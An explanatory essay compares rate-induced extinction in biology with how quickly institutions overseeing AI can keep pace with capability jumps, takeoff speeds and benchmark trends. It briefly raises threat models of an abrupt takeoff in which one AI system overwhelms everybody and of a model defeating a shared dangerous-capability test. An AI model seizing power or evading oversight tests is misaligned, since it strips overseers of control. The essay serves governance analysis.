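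A similar pattern appears when a species has to follow a moving habitat. In the model from *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026), survival depends on both how far and how fast the habitat moves. If it moves only a short distance relative to its size, the species survives no matter how fast the move is, presumably because the old and new locations still overlap.

Arnscheidt and Rothman's first model tracks only the population's size and average trait, and its equations guarantee that evolution improves the average. They therefore built a second model out of individual agents that are born, compete, mutate and die at random. Each agent contributes to a shared resource that benefits everyone, though contributing puts it at some disadvantage. This model does not guarantee that evolution helps the group. Left alone, the agents evolve into several distinct clusters that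 affect one another's survival.

The researchers then raised the cost of contributing thirteenfold, at different speeds. Some clusters survived when the cost rose slowly, but the entire community died out when it rose fast. About 20,000 simulations reproduced the pattern from the simple model. When the adaptation time was below roughly 20,000 steps, the boundary between survival and extinction was sharp and depended on the size of the change. Above that, the boundary approached a constant speed of change but became blurred, so that some communities survived and others died out under the same conditions.

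The two models agree, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on the simplifications in the first. But both include a minimum viable population. Arnscheidt and Rothman expect rate-induced extinction to occur without one too, but leave that for future work. They also acknowledge that speed is not always the cause, since a species will die out if its niche disappears, however slowly.

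They go on to suggest that the idea may apply to ecosystems and to human societies. They write that one can easily imagine an amount of global warming that would make civilisation collapse if it happened over two years but not over 200, and they offer this thought experiment as a reason for further research. Neither of their models represents a society, and they deliberately avoid the debate over how selection and inheritance work above the level of the individual. The thought experiment makes it plausible that speed alone could cause a collapse, but it gives no estimate of the speed required. It also does not establish a sharp threshold, a limitation they acknowledge in a parallel argument about mass extinctions.

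### Experiments with yeast and bacteria

Bell and Gonzalez (2009), in *Evolutionary rescue can prevent extinction following environmental change*, exposed hundreds of yeast populations to normally lethal concentrations of salt. They varied the size of the populations and estimated how common resistant mutants were. Some populations recovered, sometimes within 25 generations. To recover, a population had to exceed a clear threshold size, large enough to contain resistant cells and to withstand chance losses while those cells multiplied. The rescue formula predicts this, since a small population may have no resistant mutants.

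In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) also tested the effect of genetic diversity. They gave hundreds of bacterial populations different doses of the antibiotic streptomycin. Population size and initial genetic diversity both influenced survival. Every treated population declined at first, and those that declined least were the most likely to recover.

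These experiments imposed the stress all at once. Bell and Gonzalez later used a robot to follow more than 2,000 populations of baker's yeast under different patterns of salt stress. According to McGill University, where they worked, the likelihood of rescue depended on how severe the stress was, how fast it changed and how much of it the yeast had experienced before.

In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) studied why slower change helps. They exposed hundreds of populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to an antibiotic, raising its concentration at different speeds, and found that populations were more likely to survive when the concentration rose slowly.

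Part of the reason, as in the rescue formula, is that a slowly shrinking population produces more mutants. To look for other reasons, the researchers took bacteria that had evolved under slower change, identified their mutations and engineered strains with every combination of them. They then measured how well each strain grew at different concentrations. Some of the successful combinations were unreachable when the concentration rose quickly.

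Suppose a cell needs two mutations to survive the final dose, and the first alone protects it only at moderate doses. If the dose rises slowly, cells with the first mutation multiply, and one of their many descendants can acquire the second. If the dose jumps to the final level, cells with only the first mutation die before the second appears. A fast change can remove a route to survival as well as reduce the number of chances to adapt. A larger population might not solve this, because both mutations would have to arise in the same cell almost at once.

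Exposure to milder stress does not always prepare a population for an abrupt shift. Gonzalez and Bell (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species in non-lethal concentrations of salt for about a hundred generations, then moved them to 150 grams per litre, which is lethal to the original strains. Baker's yeast was more likely to survive if it had come from saltier conditions, but in its close relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, populations from saltier conditions died out more often. The researchers had expected prior stress to help, because mutations that protect cells against a moderate dose should also protect them somewhat against a lethal one.

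### When slower change is worse

A gradual change can also eliminate the variants that a population will need later. Matuszewski and colleagues (2015) reached this conclusion with a model of populations that depend on standing variation. Guzella, Dey and colleagues tested it on the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* in *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation* (2018).

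The worms came from a genetically diverse population that had lived at a salt concentration of 25 millimolar for 140 generations. The researchers moved four populations straight to 305 millimolar. They raised the concentration for seven others by 8 millimolar per generation, reaching 305 after 35 generations. The worms could reproduce only by self-fertilisation, so they could not mix their genes into new combinations. There was also too little time for new mutations to matter much, so each population had to rely on the lineages it started with.

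Two of these lineages turned out to be important. One did best at high salt, while the other did better below about 225 millimolar. In the populations that went straight to high salt, the high-salt lineage quickly took over. In the gradual populations, selection favoured the other lineage for most of the 35 generations, so the high-salt lineage was very rare just before it would have become useful. A lineage that rare can easily disappear by chance.

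To find out whether it had, the researchers revived frozen samples of the seven gradual populations from generation 35 and kept their descendants at high salt for another 30 generations. In the descendants of three populations, the best lineage never took over. In the descendants of three others, it took over only in some cases, depending partly on how large the researchers kept the populations. It took over consistently only in the descendants of the seventh.

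Guzella and colleagues acknowledge that the freezing and thawing may have caused some of these losses. They also kept the number of breeding adults constant, so the experiment shows that gradual change can leave a population less well adapted to the final conditions, but not that it makes the population more likely to die out.

The worms and the *E. coli* differ mainly in where their useful variants come from. The bacteria relied on new mutations, so a slow change gave them time to accumulate a combination that worked. The worms already had their best lineage, and a slow change only gave them more chances to lose it. Guzella and colleagues argue that most natural species are closer to the worms, because they have smaller populations and longer generations than microbes and so depend more on existing variation.

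Slower change can also be fatal when a species has to move between separate habitats. Dekens (2024), in *Sharp habitat shifts, evolutionary tipping points and rescue*, models a specialist species with two habitat patches, one of which can serve as a refuge as conditions change. Above a certain speed of change, the species switches abruptly from its old patch to the refuge. If the patches demand very different traits, the species must pass through what Dekens calls an evolutionary "death valley", which it may not survive. The species can therefore die out at speeds below the critical rate. Uecker and colleagues cite this as a case in which slowing environmental change can cause extinction.

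## How far the biology applies to institutions

Arnscheidt and Rothman suggested that speed alone could turn a survivable change into the collapse of a human society, but they tested the idea only on simulated organisms. Extending it to the institutions that oversee AI requires an argument from analogy with four premises:

1. For any level of AI capability, some combination of rules, tests and staff would limit harm best, and this best response moves as capability rises.
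2. An institution closes the gap between its present arrangements and the best response at a limited rate.
3. Harm grows with the gap.
4. Past some gap, the harm weakens the institution's ability to adapt.

If all four premises hold, there is a speed of AI progress that an institution cannot follow and a size of jump that it cannot withstand. With only the first three, the institution's lag in the simplest model settles at a fixed width for any given speed, so faster progress causes more harm but no collapse. Bird populations collapse because a wide lag leaves them with too few chicks. Premise 4 has to supply a similar mechanism for institutions, and it has the least evidence of the four.

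### Does the best response move?

A jump in AI capability clearly makes some oversight tools outdated, but it barely affects others. Evaluators would learn little about Claude Fable 5.2 from hacking tasks that were just hard enough for GPT-5. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents to a regulator, however, works equally well for both models.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson finds a similar difference in forty years of environmental and safety regulation. New technologies often do harm through familiar physical flows, such as exhaust gases or waste, which scientists understand even when the machine is new. Regulators could control these flows with instruments they already had, and Parson puts most of the period's major successes in this group. They had more trouble when the harm came through a newly identified mechanism, when it depended heavily on how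 people and politicians responded, or when the technology was a diffuse, loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI fits at least the last description, so the best response to it probably moves further than the best response to a new type of engine.

The best response is also harder to identify for institutions. A biologist can in principle measure the best laying date, but people disagree about what an AI law should achieve. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, the economist Philippe Aghion worries that countries with slow institutions will miss out on the growth that AI could bring. The French commission he co-chaired also warned against overregulation, which hinders start-ups more than large firms. A government with these priorities would aim for a different response than one worried mainly about hacking. An agency can also be up to date on one risk and years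 behind on another, so any single figure for its gap is a simplification.

### Why institutions lag

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what became known as the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course cheaply but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow.

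A technology becomes costly to control because firms, workers and customers have organised themselves around it and defend it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe other obstacles he identified. Competitors may concentrate on developing the existing technology and stop considering alternatives. Experts whose work serves the technology's promoters tend to be too optimistic. Large projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure are slow to correct. He therefore recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies in which people can find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. His critics object that he drew too sharp a line between technology and society, and Genus and Stirling add that he did not explain how to decide who should have a say.

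Lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in 2011 that technology was accelerating while legislation, regulation and court proceedings were, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others without meaningful rules. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* applies the same reasoning to AI, contrasting technology that changes in months with rules that take years, such as the European Union's AI Act. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, Marchant favours soft law (standards and codes of conduct without legal force), which he considers flawed but better than the alternatives.

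A popular, stronger version of the pacing problem comes from Larry Downes, who proposed in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally (Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). If that were true, every institution would eventually fall far behind, because exponential growth overtakes any fixed speed. But whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Models whose time horizon doubles at regular intervals are improving exponentially on that scale, but they may gain a steady number of ECI points per year. Nobody has shown which scale corresponds to the amount of work a regulator has to do.

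Parson's history also casts doubt on the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge. Societies did clean up cars, although they started only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Advocates of regulation often failed in their first attempt or two. As pollution grew, they found it easier to argue that it mattered, and as engineers improved the controls, they found it easier to argue that companies could afford them. This resembles the bird model, in which a wider lag produces a stronger pull towards the optimum.

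However, the pull depends on people recognising the gap. Parson describes the work of Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much exploitation is safe. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, so people overexploit the resource despite laws meant to prevent it. An AI regulator that is unsure how capable a model is could face the same pressure.

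### Long standstills and sudden bursts

The birds correct a little in every generation, but governments often go years without correcting anything and then correct a great deal at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, use Social Security, the American public pension system, to illustrate how policy can barely change for years and then change sharply. After a major reform in 1939, presidents and advisory commissions called for expansion, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress passed only two very minor changes in the next decade. In 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and greatly extended coverage. Real spending had grown by 3% in the previous year, and it grew by 25% and then 37% in the next two.

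The researchers attribute the pattern to friction. Before an institution can act, its members have to notice a problem, gather information, reach agreement and carry out the decision, and each step has a cost. Their simplest formula is

response = β × signal − cost

where β is the benefit of responding to a given amount of information. The institution does nothing until the benefit exceeds the cost. They compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together until the pressure is great enough to move them abruptly.

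To test the idea, they compared changes in American budgets, laws, hearings, news coverage, elections and share prices, using more than 305,000 observations. They measured burstiness by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a budget stayed the same in 71 years out of 72 and was equally likely to rise or fall by a fixed amount in the other year, its changes would have a kurtosis of 72.

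That happens to be the average they found for federal budgets. The average was about 23 for policy processes such as hearings and statutes, and about 6 for elections, markets and news coverage, where few steps separate a person's decision from the result. The order broadly fits the friction theory, since a budget goes through more steps than a news story.

The fit is less consistent within these groups. Statutes had a kurtosis of 24, below the 28 to 29 for congressional hearings, even though passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values, so Jones and colleagues also examined the shape of each distribution. By that measure, only budgets were burstier than statutes. They also found that government expands into new areas in larger bursts than it withdraws from old ones. If AI regulation follows this pattern, a country might pass several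 AI laws in quick succession and then be slow to repeal the bad ones.

Other countries show a similar pattern. Baumgartner et al. (2009) found that in each country they studied, institutions where decisions were harder to reach changed in more pronounced bursts. In Brazil, budget changes became modestly less bursty after the transition to democracy. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) attribute this partly to democracies processing information better.

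The evidence that budgets change in bursts is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that bandwagons, in which people copy one another, can produce the same distributions without friction. Their finding that budget changes follow a power law, a distribution in which extremes are especially frequent, relies on plotting the data on logarithmic scales. Fatke, Breunig and Jones later cautioned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020) that such plots can mislead. Budget changes may therefore not follow a power law, but they still come in bursts.

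### What the gap costs

Part of the gap is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* explains that regulators often wait until they understand an innovation. Many new technologies fail, and rules written too early may be too strict, too lax or aimed at the wrong target. A small gap may therefore do less harm at first than rushing to close it.

How quickly harm grows after that depends on the technology. Parson counts the cycle of falling behind and catching up as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. AI could also cause sudden or irreversible harm, for example if a dangerous model's weights are released.

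Harm can also be large without threatening the institution. Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power plants caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after regulators tightened the controls. Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Coal pollution killed several times as many people in either year, even though the regulators responsible for it survived and gradually caught up. For AI, the total harm done while an institution lags may likewise matter more than whether the institution survives.

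Harm could eventually weaken an institution's ability to adapt, as premise 4 requires. If a regulator's staff spend all their time on emergencies, nobody is left to rewrite the rules. But harm often has the opposite effect, because crises that destroy lives and wealth can also give governments the political support they need to change. In *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014) found that American federal spending from 1791 to 2010 grew steadily between abrupt breaks, which they associate with wars or economic collapse. The Centre for Future Generations similarly suggests that meaningful international cooperation on AI might become possible only after serious incidents.

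Entrenchment is a more plausible reason for adaptation to weaken. As a technology spreads, more people depend on it, and restricting it becomes harder even if it has done no harm. The birds face a similar problem when selection weakens far from the optimum. In Parson's cases, public pressure usually outgrew entrenchment eventually. Whether there is a point of no return for AI depends on whether public pressure would do the same there, which is unknown.

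### Counterparts of the biological terms

| Biological term | Closest counterpart in an institution | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, such as laying date | The rules, tests and defences in force | An institution has many, and they do not share a scale |
| Generation time | Time between revisions of a rule | A single revision can be of any size |
| Standing variation | Staff, powers and plans already in place | An institution can add to them on purpose |
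| Selection | Pressure from incidents, voters, courts and rivals | It can act before any harm occurs |
| Plasticity | Adjustment under existing rules, such as new guidance | Courts or legislators may limit it |
| Tolerable lag | The gap at which harm becomes irreversible or adaptation fails | No formula gives its size |
| Growth rate | None | Agencies do not reproduce, and a legislature can double a failing agency's budget |
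| Extinction | Abolition or loss of control | Both are rare, and a new agency can replace the old one |

The missing growth rate is the most serious problem. Without a growth rate, the formula for the critical rate does not give the lag an institution can tolerate. The tolerable lag then depends on a judgment about how much harm people will accept.

Extinction has a looser counterpart in institutions. Arnscheidt and Rothman use "collapse" for a large, abrupt and destructive transition, such as a mass extinction, that need not destroy the whole system. An oversight system could collapse in this sense if its agencies kept their offices and budgets but lost all influence over AI.

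### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator's rules suit a model less capable than the current best. The regulator can tolerate a gap of 25 ECI points between the two models, and it halves the gap each year when capability stands still. Both figures are invented. In November 2026, a 25-point gap would have meant rules designed for a model about as capable as GPT-5.

The birds' lag settles at the speed of the optimum divided by their rate of correction, and the same holds for this regulator. Halving the gap every year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so

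settled gap = points per year / 0.69

| AI progress | Largest gap | Time above the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 20 | None |
| 28 points a year | 40 | Permanent |
| 14 points a year, plus one jump of 10 | 30 | About a year |
| 28 points for one year, then 14 a year | 30 | About 20 months |

The critical rate is about 17 points a year. If progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the regulator passes its limit in less than five months, even though it is revising its rules faster than ever. The 10-point jump also pushes the regulator over its limit, because its usual gap already takes up 20 of the 25 points, leaving room for only about 5 more. A regulator that keeps up comfortably with a steady trend may still be badly placed for a jump.

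Suppose the regulator instead changes in bursts, doing nothing for three years and then closing the whole gap at once. When capability rises by 14 points a year, the average gap is 21 points, almost the same as before. But the gap reaches 42 points just before each reform, and the regulator spends more than 14 months of every three-year cycle above its limit. To stay within the limit, it would have to reform every 21 months, or every 11 months if capability rose by 28 points a year. A model that assumes smooth correction can therefore get the average gap right but miss the most dangerous periods.

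Timing also matters more when change comes in bursts. A 10-point jump just after a reform would leave a gap of 10 points, while the same jump eighteen months later would widen the gap from 21 points to 31.

The jump might also trigger the next reform. If legislators act only when the pressure outweighs the drawbacks of acting, they may ignore a series of modest releases but respond to one alarming model. A sudden shift is usually worse for the birds than the same shift spread over many generations, but it could be better for a legislature, provided that the jump does no irreversible harm before the new law takes effect.

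These results depend largely on the correction speed, which is invented. If the regulator closed 40% of its gap each year instead of 50%, it would fail even at 14 points a year, with the gap settling at 27. If it halved its gap every six months, it could keep up with 28 points a year with a gap of 20. Nobody has measured a real institution's correction speed in ECI points, and an institution that changes in bursts may not have a stable one.

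### What institutions can do that birds cannot

Natural selection responds only to present conditions, whereas a regulator can prepare for the future. In the illustration, the gap settles at 20 because the regulator aims at the AI that exists today. If it aimed 20 points higher, at the AI it expected in about 17 months, the gap would shrink to zero as long as AI kept improving by 14 points a year. The regulator could then withstand a jump of up to 25 points. Even if the rate of progress unexpectedly doubled, the gap would settle at 20, within the 25-point limit.

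Forecasting can also go wrong, because the regulator would be writing rules for systems nobody has seen, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. The Centre for Future Generations calls for better forecasting but warns that the AI Act may be premature, because it could commit European institutions to a course that does not suit how AI develops.

Some precautions work without an accurate forecast. Parson points out that experts cannot reliably calculate the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation, yet both have good safety records. Engineers built in several layers of protection, so that a single failure would not cause a disaster, and a limited number of technically competent organisations ran the systems. The few companies that train the most capable AI models resemble these operators, but the many people who can run a published model do not.

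Institutions can also copy one another. If one country writes a good test for dangerous capabilities, others can adopt it without repeating the work, so the fastest institution can speed up the rest. But copying spreads mistakes too. If every country relies on the same test, a model that defeats it will get past all of them, while a varied set of tests might have caught it. Copying may also make many countries change their rules at once, which would add to the bursts.

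The speed of AI progress and the speed of institutional correction affect each other, but the basic bird model treats the two speeds as separate. Governments and companies could slow AI, as several proposals recommend, whereas the birds cannot slow the warming. AI companies can also lobby the institutions that oversee them. AI may also raise an institution's correction speed, for example by detecting attacks automatically.

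Because of these differences, biology cannot supply a numerical limit for institutions. Populations can sustain an estimated change of about 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation, but this rate has no equivalent in ECI points per year. The analogy is useful for identifying what to measure: how fast capability moves, how fast an institution corrects course, how large a gap it can tolerate, and how much of that tolerance it has already used. It also gives a reason to measure steady progress and jumps separately.

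## What counts as a jump in AI capability, and whether any has occurred

People use "jump" and "discontinuity" for more than a single step above trend. Debates about AI can involve any of five things:

- A step above trend: one model is much more capable than earlier progress would have led people to expect. Progress may then return to its old rate.
- A lasting acceleration: progress speeds up and stays faster, even if no single release stands out.
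- An abrupt takeoff: AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it so quickly that the world has little time to react.
- A threshold crossing: capability grows smoothly but reaches a point where AI becomes useful, or dangerous, for something new.
- A sudden disclosure: a company builds up a capability gradually in private and then shows it to the public all at once.

An institution with spare staff and powers can absorb a step in capability, but it has to revise its rules faster to keep up with an acceleration. It may be able to forecast a threshold crossing if it knows where the threshold lies. A sudden disclosure surprises only people without access to the company's unreleased models. An abrupt takeoff might leave no time for any of these preparations to work.

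### How to measure a step

The measure in years of progress comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the research group last updated substantially in 2020. Its formula is

size of step = (gain since the last record / previous yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it counts as a 95-year step. AI Impacts (2019) classed steps of at least ten years as substantial and steps of at least 100 years as large. It also judged whether each step was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the size of the step is zero under this method, because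 the technology has only caught up with its earlier trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to cotton gins. Ten events produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy an explosive releases for its weight. The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message.

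Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large and robust step, but that share is not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a bounty and other sources, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common such steps are. Even that bound is uncertain, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed steps.

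The size of a step also depends on what one measures and which trend one extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one extends the faster-than-exponential curve that Royal Navy ships had followed. Nuclear weapons were a huge step in energy per unit of weight but not clearly a step in energy per dollar.

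Steps were most common in individual features of a product, such as a ship's size, where the researchers found 4.6 per trend. They found only 0.3 per trend in measures closer to a product's main purpose, though they had just six such trends. The ECI averages over many abilities, which makes it more like these six, so a smooth record on it would not be surprising.

Two of the trends concerned AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 competition win helped start the deep learning boom, was also less than ten years ahead, though the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

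### Christiano's test for an abrupt takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year.

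Christiano considered a slow takeoff more likely, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. Before anyone builds AI that can double world output in a year, someone will probably have built AI that raises growth to perhaps 50%. He expected the gap to last years rather than months.

A takeoff that is slow by this test could still feel fast. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, and its output triples every year while human output stays constant. In the year after AI output matches human output, total output grows from two to four times what humans produce, so the world economy doubles. In the four years before that, the economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. This growth compounds to almost a doubling, and even slight growth in human output would complete it. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although the first one-year doubling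 ends only two years after the year of 20% growth ends.

Some people who expect an abrupt takeoff reject economic output as a measure. They think growth could stay near 5% a year until one AI system overwhelms everybody, so economic statistics would give no warning. Others expect the takeoff to count as fast under Christiano's test simply because companies need time to put AI to work. If far more powerful systems arrive within a few years, earlier ones may not have spread widely enough to double the economy.

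World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so neither kind of takeoff has happened by this test. This is little evidence about whether a future takeoff will be slow, because the test gives a clear answer only after one of the doublings is complete.

### Thresholds and emergent abilities

Smooth progress on one measure can produce a step on another. Aircraft improved steadily in speed and range from 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When a plane made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Someone might have predicted this step from the range of aircraft, but not from transatlantic speed records alone.

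A dispute about language models concerned a similar effect. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic such as adding three-digit numbers, and scores rose sharply only beyond a certain amount of training computation. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, tests on small models would give developers no warning.

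Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the effect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model must get all of them right:

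| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On arithmetic problems, a model's accuracy per digit can climb steadily while its score for whole answers stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the answers with partial credit, the sudden rise became a smooth curve. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing strict scoring rules.

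Wei and his colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, but noted that some abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where long answers could not explain the effect. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found partial support for their view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compared models by how well they predict text, not by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit. So scoring explains many cases of emergence, but probably not all.

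Researchers can sometimes forecast such abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. In some cases, they could then predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

A threshold can matter to an overseer even if the underlying progress is smooth. A company has little use for an accounting program that gets nine digits out of ten right, and a model that completes 1% of attacks on a well-defended network is a much smaller threat than one that completes 60%. Schaeffer's argument shows that a finer measure can sometimes reveal the change in advance, but that does not make the change less important. The dispute was also about how abilities change with model size, not over time. An ability that appears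 abruptly as size increases can arrive gradually if companies increase the size in small increments.

### The acceleration since 2024

The ECI record gives good evidence of a lasting acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, from October 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

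Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly on four measures. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well each predicted later results. They found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so the data cannot establish an exact rate or rule out continuing acceleration.

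The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for these conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check.

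In an update with data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, while the update starts the new trend in September 2024, so the acceleration is better established than its starting date.

The time horizon shows a similar pattern. METR's original 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but Newsroom America reports that it has more recently doubled every four months. The real acceleration may be larger than these figures suggest, because part of the apparent progress before it was unusually easy. In 2023 and 2024, models' horizons passed through Fithian's range of nearly equal difficulty, from two to 30 minutes.

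### Steps in the ECI record

Dividing a model's distance above the earlier trend by the earlier yearly rate gives these sizes for four releases:

| Release | Points above trend | Earlier points per year | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 | 6 | 8 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 8 | 6 | 16 months, including o1-mini's 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5.8 (on Anthropic's index) | 13.6 | 5 months |
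| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 6 | 14 | 5 months |

The clearest step came with o1. It scored 142.7, while the old trend implied a 90% probability that the next leading model would score between roughly 129 and 139. It also marked the start of faster progress. Steps and accelerations have often come together in the history of technology. Of the 15 trends in which AI Impacts saw a sharp change of speed, 14 had a discontinuity at about the same time. For example, the 1987 superconductor that raised the record temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate also began a period in which the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

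Progress was then steady. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new record, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and none was more than about 2.2 points, or two months of progress, from the trend line.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. A model can keep a long lead because competitors are slow to catch up, so the length of GPT-4's lead doesn't show how far it was above the trend. GPT-4 scored about 3 points above the trend line for models without reasoning, which would be six months of progress. But that line starts with GPT-4, and GPT-4's score could be off by more than 3 points, so there is no good evidence that it was a step. The best available capability barely changed in the year after its release, which gave overseers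 a pause.

GPT-4 is a better example of sudden disclosure. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it seven months later. At 6 points a year, a seven-month delay hides 3 or 4 points of progress from the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Much of the alarm concerned its hacking ability, but its general capability also stood out. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On that version, a straight line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line. Anthropic's models seem to have gained about eight points in the two months after Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken them about seven months.

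Anthropic also estimated that its rate of progress had risen 1.9-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimates differ so much because both depend largely on a single model. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, was only about 1 point above the old trend. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score does not negate the step, but it also does not support the idea that all of Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster.

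Mythos Preview shows almost no jump on Epoch AI's index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161, which he has heard is slightly too high. The trend was at 159.5 at the time, so even a score of 161 would be little more than a month ahead of it. The estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, not measured in a separate test. Still, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 about two weeks later, so Mythos Preview was probably not far ahead of other models.

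Todd suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index at the top end. If so, Mythos Preview may have been a real step in some skills and roughly on trend in others. He considers four explanations:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on Epoch AI's index.
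- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size.
- Models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks would keep speeding up.
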